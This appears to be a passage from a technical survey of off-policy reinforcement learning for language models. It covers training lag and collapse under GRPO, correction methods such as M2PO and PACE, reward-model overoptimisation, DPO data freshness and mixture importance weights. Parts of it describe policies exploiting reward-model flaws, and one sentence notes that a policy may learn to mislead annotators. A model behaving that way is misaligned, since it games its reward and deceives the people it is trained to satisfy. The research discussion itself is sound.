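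They did not measure whether the error pushes in that direction, and they list this among the tests their explanation still needs. In their analysis of GRPO's parts, clipping tends to oppose the drift. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, at least in large groups, reinforces the drift on problems the model solves less than half the time and opposes it on easier ones.

### Why rising reward does not show stability

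Many of the unstable runs improved at first, in training and on test problems. With $S=32$, lowering the learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$ postponed the collapse from update 64 to update 320. The lower rate only made the model drift more slowly, but a developer who stopped at update 300 would have concluded that it had fixed the problem.

The run at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-8}$ did not follow the same rule. It would have collapsed at update 400 if it had, but it was still stable after about 1,400 updates. A run's survival is therefore little evidence of stability unless the run lasts well beyond the expected collapse time for its learning rate.

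Song and colleagues tested a warning sign of collapse, but it comes late. They measured how similar in direction consecutive gradients were, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Runs far above the boundary had high values for much of their length. In the run that collapsed at update 320, however, the value first fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse.

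Song and colleagues ran most settings only once. They repeated the 3-billion-parameter runs at $S=32$ with three random seeds and got the same collapse times. They also trained Qwen3-8B at $S=16$ on a different dataset. It collapsed at the same three learning rates as a Llama model would have at that interval, but took twice as many updates, so the total before collapse differs between set-ups. The runs did not correct for engine mismatch, which the VeXact experiments showed can ruin training even at zero lag. The study supports running a small grid of intervals and learning rates for each new model and set-up, then testing the chosen pair over the full planned length.

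### M2PO at a lag of 256

Zheng and colleagues deliberately delayed training data by storing each batch of the model's answers and using it once, a fixed number of updates later. They made four updates per training step, so a delay of 256 meant a lag of 256 to 259, and even their "fresh" data had a lag of up to 3. With longer delays, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

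They then removed GRPO's clip. At a delay of 256, the unclipped run at first did much better than the clipped one, sometimes matching training on fresh data, but then collapsed. They call this "prosperity before collapse" and conclude that stale answers can be as informative as fresh ones, but that clipping discards much of the information. On a 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens at a delay of 256, compared with 0.05% with fresh data. Those few tokens matter. In a sample of 90 million tokens, the model had been most uncertain about those with ratios furthest from 1, which included words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify" that often begin a step of reasoning.

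The early success shows that old answers contain useful information. But many of the unstable runs in the collapse study also began well, so a good start doesn't guarantee that a trainer can keep using old answers safely.

M2PO (second-moment trust policy optimization), the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, removes only the most extreme tokens. It measures how far a batch has drifted by averaging the squared logarithms of the importance ratios:

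$$\hat M_2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log r_i)^2$$

If the average exceeds 0.04, the method drops the token with the largest value and recalculates, repeating until the average no longer exceeds 0.04. It counts only tokens whose probability has already moved in the direction the advantage favours, because those are the ones PPO might clip.

For example, suppose there are 100 such tokens with positive advantages. One has a ratio of 10, one has a ratio of 1.5, and the other 98 each have a log ratio of 0.1. The average squared log ratio is 0.064, so M2PO drops the token with the ratio of 10. The average for the remaining tokens is 0.012, so M2PO keeps them all. PPO with a limit of 1.2 would also have clipped the token with the ratio of 1.5.

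Squaring the logarithms of the ratios keeps opposite deviations from cancelling. If one token's ratio has doubled and another's has halved, their logarithms average zero, as they would with no drift, but the squares of those logarithms average 0.48. Zheng and colleagues prove that the measure also bounds the variance of the ratios, as long as no ratio is too large. But M2PO, like clipping, does not make old data more representative of the current policy.

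The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and the same M2PO threshold for all six models.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, lag of 256 | M2PO, lag of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
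| Qwen3 8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

M2PO matched or beat GRPO trained on fresh data for every model except the 7-billion-parameter one, where it came within half a point. It also did about as well as GRPO with fresh data in a programming test. Several other methods, including TOPR and AReaL's decoupled objective, broke down early when Zheng and colleagues tried them on the Llama model at this lag.

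The comparison is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks, so a late decline would not show. The table also has no column for M2PO on fresh data. If M2PO is better than GRPO even on fresh data, it could lose several points to staleness and still match GRPO's fresh-data score. This may be the case, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with M2PO on stale data than with GRPO on fresh data. The researchers also created the delay by storing data, so the experiment measures accuracy but not the time an asynchronous system would save.

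*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that its own method for training on old answers beat M2PO by 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the paper's more off-policy setting.

### A conflict over the same model

Both studies trained Llama 3.2 3B with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, groups of eight answers and GRPO's usual clip range of 0.2. Song and colleagues' model collapsed within 32 updates even when the generators received new weights every eight updates. Zheng and colleagues describe plain GRPO at a lag of 256 as less accurate but stable. Average lag multiplied by learning rate was more than 150 times as high in their runs as in Song and colleagues' slowest collapse.

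The timing of the weight transfers cannot explain this. With $S=32$, the first 32 updates all used answers from the untrained model, and the resulting weights were already bad. With a delay of 256, the first 256 updates also used answers from the untrained model, so both runs had the same lag at each of the first 32 updates. Yet only one of them collapsed.

The studies used different problems, and one allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens while the other limited the whole context to 16,000. Only Song and colleagues penalised distance from the starting model, which should have made their runs more stable. They also used 2,048 answers per update, compared with 512 in the other study. In their mathematical model, larger batches make collapse more likely because less random noise breaks up a steady drift, but a fourfold difference in batch size would shift the collapse boundary only about twofold.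 Software details, such as which program calculates the old probabilities, might matter more.

Because the two results conflict, it is risky to apply either to another system. The collapse study is good evidence that lag and learning rate have to be set together, at least for ordinary GRPO, but the boundary it found between stable training and collapse may apply only to the set-up it tested.

### What a count of updates leaves out

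A model moves about as far over a lag of 80 at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ as it does over a lag of 8 at $10^{-6}$. But even at a fixed learning rate, two answers with the same lag can differ greatly in how well they represent the current policy.

Li and colleagues found that when generators were faster than the trainer, the lag from answers waiting in the pool kept growing, while the lag from writing them stayed fairly stable. If the trainer uses one batch per update and the pool holds five batches, an answer waits about five updates on average. A larger pool does not make a busy trainer any faster, so their method, PACE, discards answers only when the pool exceeds a target size, and discards more as the surplus grows.

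To choose which answers to discard, PACE checks how much the model has changed its mind about them. When new weights arrive partway through an answer, the system recalculates the probabilities of the tokens already written and compares them with the recorded ones. It then scores the answer as

$$K_{\text{eff}}=K_{\text{wait}}+F\,K_{\text{gen}}$$

where $K_{\text{wait}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the waiting lag and the writing lag. $F$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the probabilities have changed more than in other recent answers. Suppose a long answer has a writing lag of 3 and a waiting lag of 2. If its probabilities have hardly changed, $F$ might be 0.1 and the score 2.3. If they have changed a lot, $F$ might be 0.9 and the score 4.7. A simple count gives 5 in both cases. The waiting lag still counts in full, because PACE does not check the probabilities again after the answer is finished.

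On six mathematics benchmarks, PACE improved average accuracy by 18.7% over unfiltered asynchronous training in the same running time. It matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. Lag therefore did enough harm in these experiments to be worth reducing, even without the sudden collapses seen in the other study. The earlier finding that learning is slower with looser limits covers only the first 400 steps, so it is compatible with M2PO's good final scores.

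Lag also affects tokens within an answer unequally. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, relate the size of a token's importance ratio to its *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model was about what to write next. For most tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\log r_t)^2\mid H_t\big]\approx a\,H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy and $a$ reflects how far the model has moved. If $a$ is 0.04, the typical ratio is about 1.22 at an entropy of 1, where several continuations are plausible, but only 1.02 at an entropy of 0.01, where one is nearly certain. The model has moved equally far in both cases, but a clip at 1.2 removes the first token and keeps the second.

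The rule fails for some tokens at low entropy. Occasionally the generation program picks a very unlikely token when another had nearly all the probability. If it gives the chosen token a probability of 0.002 and the training program gives it 0.001, the difference is tiny but the ratio is 0.5. That ratio comes from a mismatch between the two programs rather than from lag.

Zhao and colleagues therefore keep a token only if $(\log r_t)^2/(H_t+\epsilon)$ is below a threshold, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This rule tolerates larger ratios where the model was more uncertain. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer difficult research questions with a search tool. Synchronous GRPO answered 38.6% correctly and asynchronous GRPO 28.9%. M2PO closed about half of this gap, with 33.7%, and the entropy-based rule closed most of it, with 37.3%. The entropy-based rule also kept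 training stable at a lag of 30.

M2PO's shortfall here shows that its success on mathematics does not carry over to every task. One difference is that a search agent's answer can span several versions of the model. Zhao and colleagues found that entropy and ratios jump together when new weights take over partway through an answer. They interpret the jump as useful exploration that a trainer should keep. The jump alone doesn't establish that, but a rule that keeps such tokens achieved higher accuracy, which gives the interpretation some support.

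*BAPO* (2025) instead attributes the damage to reduced exploration, because it found that the model's entropy falls faster as data gets staler. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the failure to the later parts of answers with negative advantages. If either is right, a limit on a batch's average lag is a crude safeguard, because it treats all tokens alike, whether their answer has a positive or negative advantage.

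### What libraries and laboratories do

Hugging Face compared how sixteen open-source libraries handled stale data in March 2026.

| Approach | Number of libraries | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | 5 | Noisier updates |
| A limit on how much data can wait | 4 | One side may have to wait for the other |
| Discarding answers from versions that are too old | 3 | Wasted computation |
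| A combination of these | 3 | More settings to tune |
| None, because training is synchronous | 1 | Idle hardware |

Most of the five libraries that rely on importance weights also keep lag low by default. MILES and OAT generate only one batch ahead, and ROLL and verl use queues of limited length. SLIME has both a one-batch mode and a mode with no fixed limit.

Hugging Face recommends recording which model version produced each answer, and in its own library it plans to record the version for each token. A lag limit applied to whole batches can miss old data when the trainer keeps only some of the answers. For example, if the trainer discards most wrong answers and keeps the correct ones, the remaining answers can come from many versions of the model even though the batch as a whole looks recent.

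Developers of large models combine several safeguards. The online essay *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* summarises those used by four developers. It describes the limits on lag but doesn't say how large they are.

| Model | Limit on lag | Treatment of the importance ratios |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Discards answers above a maximum lag | Drops those with extreme ratios |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Uses answers in order of arrival, within a moving window | Caps extreme ratios |
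| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | Drops answers with negative advantages if they are too far from the current policy |
| Ring-1T | – | Drops those with extreme ratios |

DeepSeek also fixes two kinds of engine mismatch, according to Hugging Face. It uses routing replay, and it makes the generation and training programs use the same set of possible next tokens. The second fix is necessary because generation programs often exclude unlikely tokens. If the excluded tokens have a combined probability of 10%, a token with a 45% probability under the full model appears 50% of the time. The importance ratio is then 0.9, even with identical weights and exact arithmetic.

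The essay gives a pessimistic account of all the ratio treatments in the table. In its experiments at a lag of 12, truncation and masking delayed collapse in models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, but every version eventually failed or got worse. How long a run lasted depended heavily on the thresholds. The same website's *Is Anybody Doing Async RL Correctly?* offers VCPO as the remedy, so its account of competing methods isn't neutral. Its failures at a lag of 12 are also hard to reconcile with M2PO's results at a lag of 256, and the experiments did not include M2PO.

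Successful production runs show that a combination of safeguards worked for one model, at one learning rate and for one length of training, but not which safeguard mattered. If a laboratory limits lag, masks extreme ratios and replays expert choices together, the limit on lag might have been essential, or it might have slowed training without making it more stable. Finding out would require a second run without the limit, which is very expensive at this scale. Reports on released models also leave out most failed runs, so readers can't see how close the successful settings were to causing a collapse.

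### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The useful test that needs the least compute would be to repeat the conflicting runs on Llama 3.2 3B in one code base. Researchers could start from the set-up that collapsed within 32 updates and change the dataset, answer length, batch size and software settings one at a time until training no longer collapsed. Each run would need only a few hundred updates.

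A larger experiment would then test every combination of lag, learning rate and training method. It would compare plain GRPO, M2PO and a method such as VCPO, each on fresh and stale data, with generation and training programs that agree exactly. Each run would need to last several times as long as plain GRPO takes to collapse at that learning rate. The researchers would use several seeds and report the final checkpoint instead of the best one.

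The most informative experiment would measure how a correction such as M2PO changes the stability boundary. If M2PO only delays collapse, the engineers who limit lag to a few updates are right, and M2PO's good scores come from runs that ended before they collapsed. If it moves the boundary to a higher product of lag and learning rate, developers can accept more lag by lowering the learning rate, or the reverse, and choose whichever costs less. If training stays stable even at a lag of several hundred updates, strict limits waste hardware.

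Varying the batch size would help identify the cause of a collapse. In a simple simulation in *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, a policy had to write long strings of mostly ones. With large batches, sequence-level importance weights worked as well as synchronous training even at high lag, whereas token-level weights got worse as lag grew, whatever the batch size. This is consistent with sequence-level weights being noisy and token-level weights being biased, since larger batches reduce noise but not bias. But in Song and colleagues' feedback model, larger batches make ordinary GRPO less stable. If this holds in real training, adding generators to produce larger batches would require a lower learning rate or more frequent weight transfers.

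## Whether reward models and preference data must be refreshed

Corrections for lag use the reward model's scores unchanged, so they can't fix a reward model that is out of date. In simulated experiments, collecting new comparisons between the current model's outputs greatly reduces the reward model's errors but does not eliminate them. Reweighting the old comparisons is much cheaper, but there is little evidence that the weights themselves help. Developers can also train directly on pairs of better and worse outputs, without a reward model. The quality of those pairs often matters more than whether the current model wrote them.

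### How a reward model learns from comparisons

An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward-model training relies on, converts the difference between two scores into the probability of that choice:

$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\sigma\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $R$ is the score and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it.

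The responses people compare to train a reward model usually come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Suppose people prefer longer customer-service replies up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that. Suppose also that a simple reward model can learn only a straight-line relation between length and score. If the original model wrote replies of 50 to 150 words, the reward model learns that longer is better, which is true of those replies. Reinforcement learning then lengthens the replies. Past 200 words, each extra word makes the reply worse but still raises its score. More comparisons between short replies would not correct this, because they would also teach the reward model that longer is better.

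### Overoptimisation

In *overoptimisation*, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying annotators by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences, then used the gold model's scores to measure the quality of policies optimised against a proxy. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then fell. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Larger proxies and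 more preference comparisons reduce overoptimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a fixed set of comparisons can take a policy. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the policy's divergence from its starting point, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit. With $p=1$, this happens at about 7 nats for 600 comparisons and 13 nats for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 37%.

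They tested the prediction by choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$ ($R^2=0.992$), but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses. It also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover comparisons collected in response to what the policy has learned. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers moves the policy by only about 8 nats, far less than reinforcement learning often does.

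### What new comparisons achieve

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) refreshed the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and used PPO to optimise a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

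In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, whether the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, a sample of them or only the newest. Keeping them all worked best, but it also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first. Using only the newest comparisons tests freshness more cleanly because it keeps the amount of data the same. This also prevented the collapse, so the improvement did not depend on having more data.

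The gains shrank after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Refreshing the reward model did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised. Runs were most reliable when each round restarted the policy from the original model. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier weights gave steady improvement, but it did not fix the runs that had overoptimised most. Developers who want to keep their progress between rounds therefore need to refresh the reward model before the policy starts to exploit it.

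### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get a similar benefit without new labels. They argue that ordinary RLHF can fail even with unlimited data. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward-model weights that best fit people's preferences among the original model's outputs, and $\theta^*$ those that best fit their preferences among the current policy's outputs. More comparisons between original outputs bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$, but the policy gradient requires $\theta^*$. Statisticians call such an estimate *inconsistent*, because it does not approach the right answer as the data grows. In the customer-service example, the line for $\theta^\circ$ slopes upwards and the line for $\theta^*$ eventually slopes downwards.

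The argument holds only if the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. Otherwise, unlimited comparisons would be enough to learn those preferences for every output the original model could produce, and the same weights would be best for both policies.

Importance sampling can shift the fit towards the current policy's outputs, as it does for gradients. A comparison contains two responses, so its weight contains two ratios:

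$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the original model and $\pi$ the current policy. The annotator's choice cancels out, because people would judge the pair the same way whichever model wrote it. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the weighted reward model does as well on the current policy's outputs as the best one possible. However, their limit on the error is proportional to the largest weight, which can be enormous for long responses.

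In theory, the trainer should refit the reward model after every policy update, but the practical method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), does so only after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, the trainer computes a weight for each old comparison, fits a new reward model, and resets PPO's value network and optimiser. It also measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original model. PPO then continues with scores from the new reward model.

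After ordinary PPO, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as scored by a gold model. The win rate was 71.4% with one correction and 73.6% with two. These figures are averages over three runs. The method also beat ordinary training in single runs with larger models, but its lead on a chatbot task was only three or four percentage points. Training with two corrections took 19% longer than with PPO alone.

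### What the weights contribute

To see which changes mattered, Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately, with one run each:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM with one correction | 68.6% |
| OCRM with two corrections | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced about two-thirds of the total improvement. This doesn't fit well with the theory that the main problem is a reward model that fails far from the original outputs, because letting the policy move further away should then have made the results worse. The KL penalty in ordinary PPO seems to have been too strict. Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening it helped, but no setting matched their full method.

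The remaining third can hardly come from the importance weights as the theory defines them. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. A pair that is a million times more likely under the current policy then gets a weight of 1.002, and a pair that is a million times less likely gets 0.986, so the refitted reward model trained on almost the same objective as the first. They compare this exponent to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in their 106-token chatbot answers, but a geometric mean would need an exponent of roughly 0.005 to 0.009.

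Stronger weights did not clearly help. With one correction, exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no consistent trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. Refitting the reward model more often made the final result worse, although the theory implies it should help. The researchers suggest that the value network needs time to recover after each reset.

The method did better than PPO in these tests, but it is doubtful that the weights explain the improvement. Fitting a second reward model might help even without them, because its errors may differ from those that the policy learned to exploit in the first. Refitting the reward model with an exponent of zero, which removes the weighting, would test this. The best evidence for the weights comes from a two-dimensional toy problem in which the researchers did not flatten them. Each corrected reward model in that problem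 was more accurate near the current policy, and training came close to the best possible result.

### Training directly on preference pairs

DPO avoids the reward model altogether. It starts from the earlier equation for the best policy under a KL penalty, which states that $\beta\log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the reward minus a constant for the prompt. Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another cancels the constant. Putting the resulting difference in reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

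$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose the reference model picks answers A and B equally often, $\beta$ is 1 and people prefer A 73.1% of the time. The loss is lowest when the policy picks A 73.1% of the time. Training with a reward model that scores A one point higher than B gives the same result.

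DPO has no reward model to go stale, but its preference pairs can still differ from what the current model writes. If a very good response never appears in the pairs, the loss gives no direct signal to make it more likely, as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* Many developers therefore run DPO in rounds. Before each round, the current model writes new pairs of responses and a judge labels them.

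In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether such fresh pairs are always better. They gave three models two rounds of DPO. Each round used either fresh pairs or outside pairs, which other models had written for the public dataset UltraFeedback. The same small judge model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of 805 instructions.

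| Model | Before DPO | Outside, then outside | Outside, then fresh | Fresh, then outside | Fresh, then fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% |

Fresh pairs improved Llama 3 three times as much as outside pairs in the first round, which supports the usual case for fresh pairs. Zephyr did best when trained on outside pairs first and then fresh pairs. Phi-2 generally did slightly better with outside pairs, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

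Sun and colleagues explain the results with two stages. A model needs varied pairs until it can identify which responses people prefer, and high-quality pairs once it can write good responses itself. They tested this explanation on Zephyr with a third set of pairs, written by Llama 3. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but the two responses in each pair were similar, as in fresh pairs. GPT-4 also judged the Llama 3 pairs better than the outside pairs 59% of the time.

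| Pairs | Gain from the original Zephyr | Gain after a round of outside pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Written by Llama 3 | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Fresh | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

At first, the Llama pairs helped about as little as the fresh ones, so the problem with fresh pairs was probably their lack of variety, not their source. In the second round, the Llama pairs did much better than the outside pairs even though both were off-policy, which suggests that the quality of the pairs mattered. Fresh pairs still finished four points ahead of the Llama pairs. Llama 3 was the stronger model on this benchmark, so the lead could come from training on the model's own outputs. But without the adjustment for length, the two tied at about 37%.

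### Quality and freshness

To decide which pairs to use, Sun and colleagues have the judge compare the current model's answers with the outside answers. If the judge prefers the current model's answers more than half the time, developers should use fresh pairs. The test takes about 3% as much computing as one pass of DPO training. It identified the better pairs for Llama 3 and Phi-2, and for Zephyr both before training and after a round of outside pairs. It failed for Zephyr after a round of fresh pairs, when the judge preferred the fresh answers 58% of the time but outside pairs improved the model more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the fresh answers, which a GPT-4 judge preferred only 46% of the time.

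In effect, the rule is to train on whichever answers are better. The same model can therefore be in one stage for one dataset and the other stage for another, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

Experiments by Pan and colleagues also suggest that response quality matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of responses to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by a separate reward model. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response moved the score only between 33.6% and 36.5%. Fresh rejected responses added little when the chosen ones stayed fixed. With the current model continually writing new rejected responses, DPO scored 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from simply imitating the chosen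 responses.

Pan and colleagues mixed 10% on-policy data into two datasets and found that it helped more when the existing chosen responses were high-quality. The score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones. Using 20% gave no further improvement.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compared DPO with three related methods on two datasets. The first dataset's responses came from a stronger model than the ones being trained, and most methods did best on those responses. The second dataset's responses were weaker than what the models being trained could write, and most methods did best after the researchers replaced that dataset's responses with the starting model's own. With the researchers' own method on the first dataset, the starting model's responses worked better under a strong KL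 penalty, and the dataset's responses worked better under a weak one.

Fresh pairs therefore help partly because they contain better answers. As a model improves, its answers become better than those in any fixed dataset, which is a reason to refresh the pairs even if their source makes no difference in itself.

### What only new labels can add

Reweighting only changes how much each existing comparison counts. In the customer-service example, large weights could reverse the slope of the line only if the data includes at least a few 300-word replies from the original model. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the theory's coverage condition always holds formally. But even the roughly 278,000 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues used will contain almost none of the texts that the original model was very unlikely to write. Reinforcement learning may make such texts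 common if they exploit a flaw in the reward model.

The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived applies regardless of how developers fit the reward model to the comparisons. In their setting, reweighting can't raise the limit, but new comparisons can. New comparisons between the current policy's outputs might help more than the formula suggests, because they show where the reward model is failing now.

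The experiments probably overstate how well new labels would work in practice. A gold model defines the right answer, so its labels are correct by definition. Real annotators disagree with one another, and a policy trained to please them may learn to mislead them, in which case new labels would repeat the reward model's errors.

A decisive experiment would fix the total number of human labels and compare four ways of using them:

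- Label only the original model's outputs and fit the reward model once.
- Label the same outputs, but refit the reward model at intervals without weights.
- Refit at the same intervals with importance weights.
- Spread the labels over several rounds, each time comparing the current policy's outputs.

All four runs would use the same KL references, resets and amount of training. At each interval, a separate group of people would compare pairs of current outputs, so that researchers could measure the reward model's accuracy directly. If refitting without weights did as well as refitting with them, the weights would be unnecessary. If spreading the labels over several rounds did no better than using them all at the start, the benefit of iterated training would come from the amount of data rather than its freshness. For DPO, researchers would also need fresh and outside pairs of equal quality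 and variety, because otherwise they could mistake the effect of better answers for an advantage of on-policy data.

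## Combining data and judgments from several sources

Developers often pool outputs from several models and scores from several judges in one training run. For outputs, the safest importance weight divides by the output's average probability across all the sources, so an output can't get an enormous weight just because the source that produced it rarely does so. A model can learn things from a stronger model's solutions that it would never find by itself, but in the most careful comparison so far, imitating those solutions before starting reinforcement learning worked better than mixing the two. Judgments are harder to combine, because a single score doesn't record how strongly each person felt, and adding a new judge can weaken a safeguard that an older one provided.

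### One weight for a mixture of sources

Suppose source $k$ supplies a share $\alpha_k$ of the data and writes output $y$ with probability $\mu_k(y)$. Drawing from the pool is then like drawing from one policy with the averaged probabilities, so the importance weight is

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\sum_k\alpha_k\,\mu_k(y)}$$

For example, an output might have a probability of 0.3 under the current policy, 0.01 under source one and 0.5 under source two, with each source supplying half the data. If the trainer divides by the probability under whichever source wrote the output, a copy from source one gets a weight of 30 and a copy from source two gets 0.6. The mixture weight divides by the average of the two source probabilities instead, so both copies get 0.3/0.255, or about 1.18.

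In a typical batch of 100 outputs from each source, source one produces this output once and source two produces it 50 times. With single-source weights, the one copy from source one counts as much as all 50 from source two. If we treat all other outputs as one alternative, the 200 outputs have an effective sample size of about 38 with single-source weights and 198 with mixture weights. Both kinds of weight give the right answer on average, but mixture weights vary far less.

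Mixing in the model's own rollouts also caps the weights. If an eighth of the pool comes from the current policy, no mixture weight can exceed 8, however unusual the other sources are. But the trainer needs the probability of every output under every source, including sources that didn't write it. It also has to average the probabilities of whole texts, because averaging token by token would treat each text as if its source could change at random mid-sentence.

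Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, brought a version of this to language models. They weight each token of an outside solution by

$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta}{\pi_\omega+\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\pi_\omega$ is the outside source and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model's previous version. If the current and previous versions both give a token a probability of 0.3 and the source gives it 0.01, the weight is 1.9 instead of 30. This is not quite mixture weighting, because the model's own rollouts keep their ordinary ratios, whereas a true mixture weight would apply to both kinds of data. Dong and colleagues accept a bounded bias in exchange for lower variance.

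### When nobody recorded the probabilities

The outside source's probabilities are often unknown. Dong and colleagues replace them with an average of the previous policy and a uniform distribution, which contains no information about the actual source. The uniform part is negligible for most tokens, so their weight is about 1.33 whoever wrote the text, as long as the current and previous versions of the policy agree. The method scored 5.2 points higher on six mathematics tests than imitation followed by GRPO, but it also boosts the advantage of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so this result doesn't show what the weights contributed.

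When there is enough data, it is better to learn the probabilities from the data itself. YouTube's recommender is an early production example. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to choose among millions of videos, using logs of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users then watched. They couldn't log the probability of each choice, because other teams ran many of the recommenders and some recommenders always made the same choice in a given situation.

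Chen and colleagues therefore added a second output layer to the network and trained it to predict which video the logged systems would pick for a given user. Because it learned from the pooled logs, it estimated the average over all the recommenders, which is the denominator of a mixture weight. If one recommender always picked video A for a certain kind of user and another always picked B, the estimate treated the pair as a single system that chose randomly between A and B. The layer learned from every recommendation, including those users ignored, since leaving those out would have biased the estimate. They also blocked the layer's gradients from changing the rest of the network.

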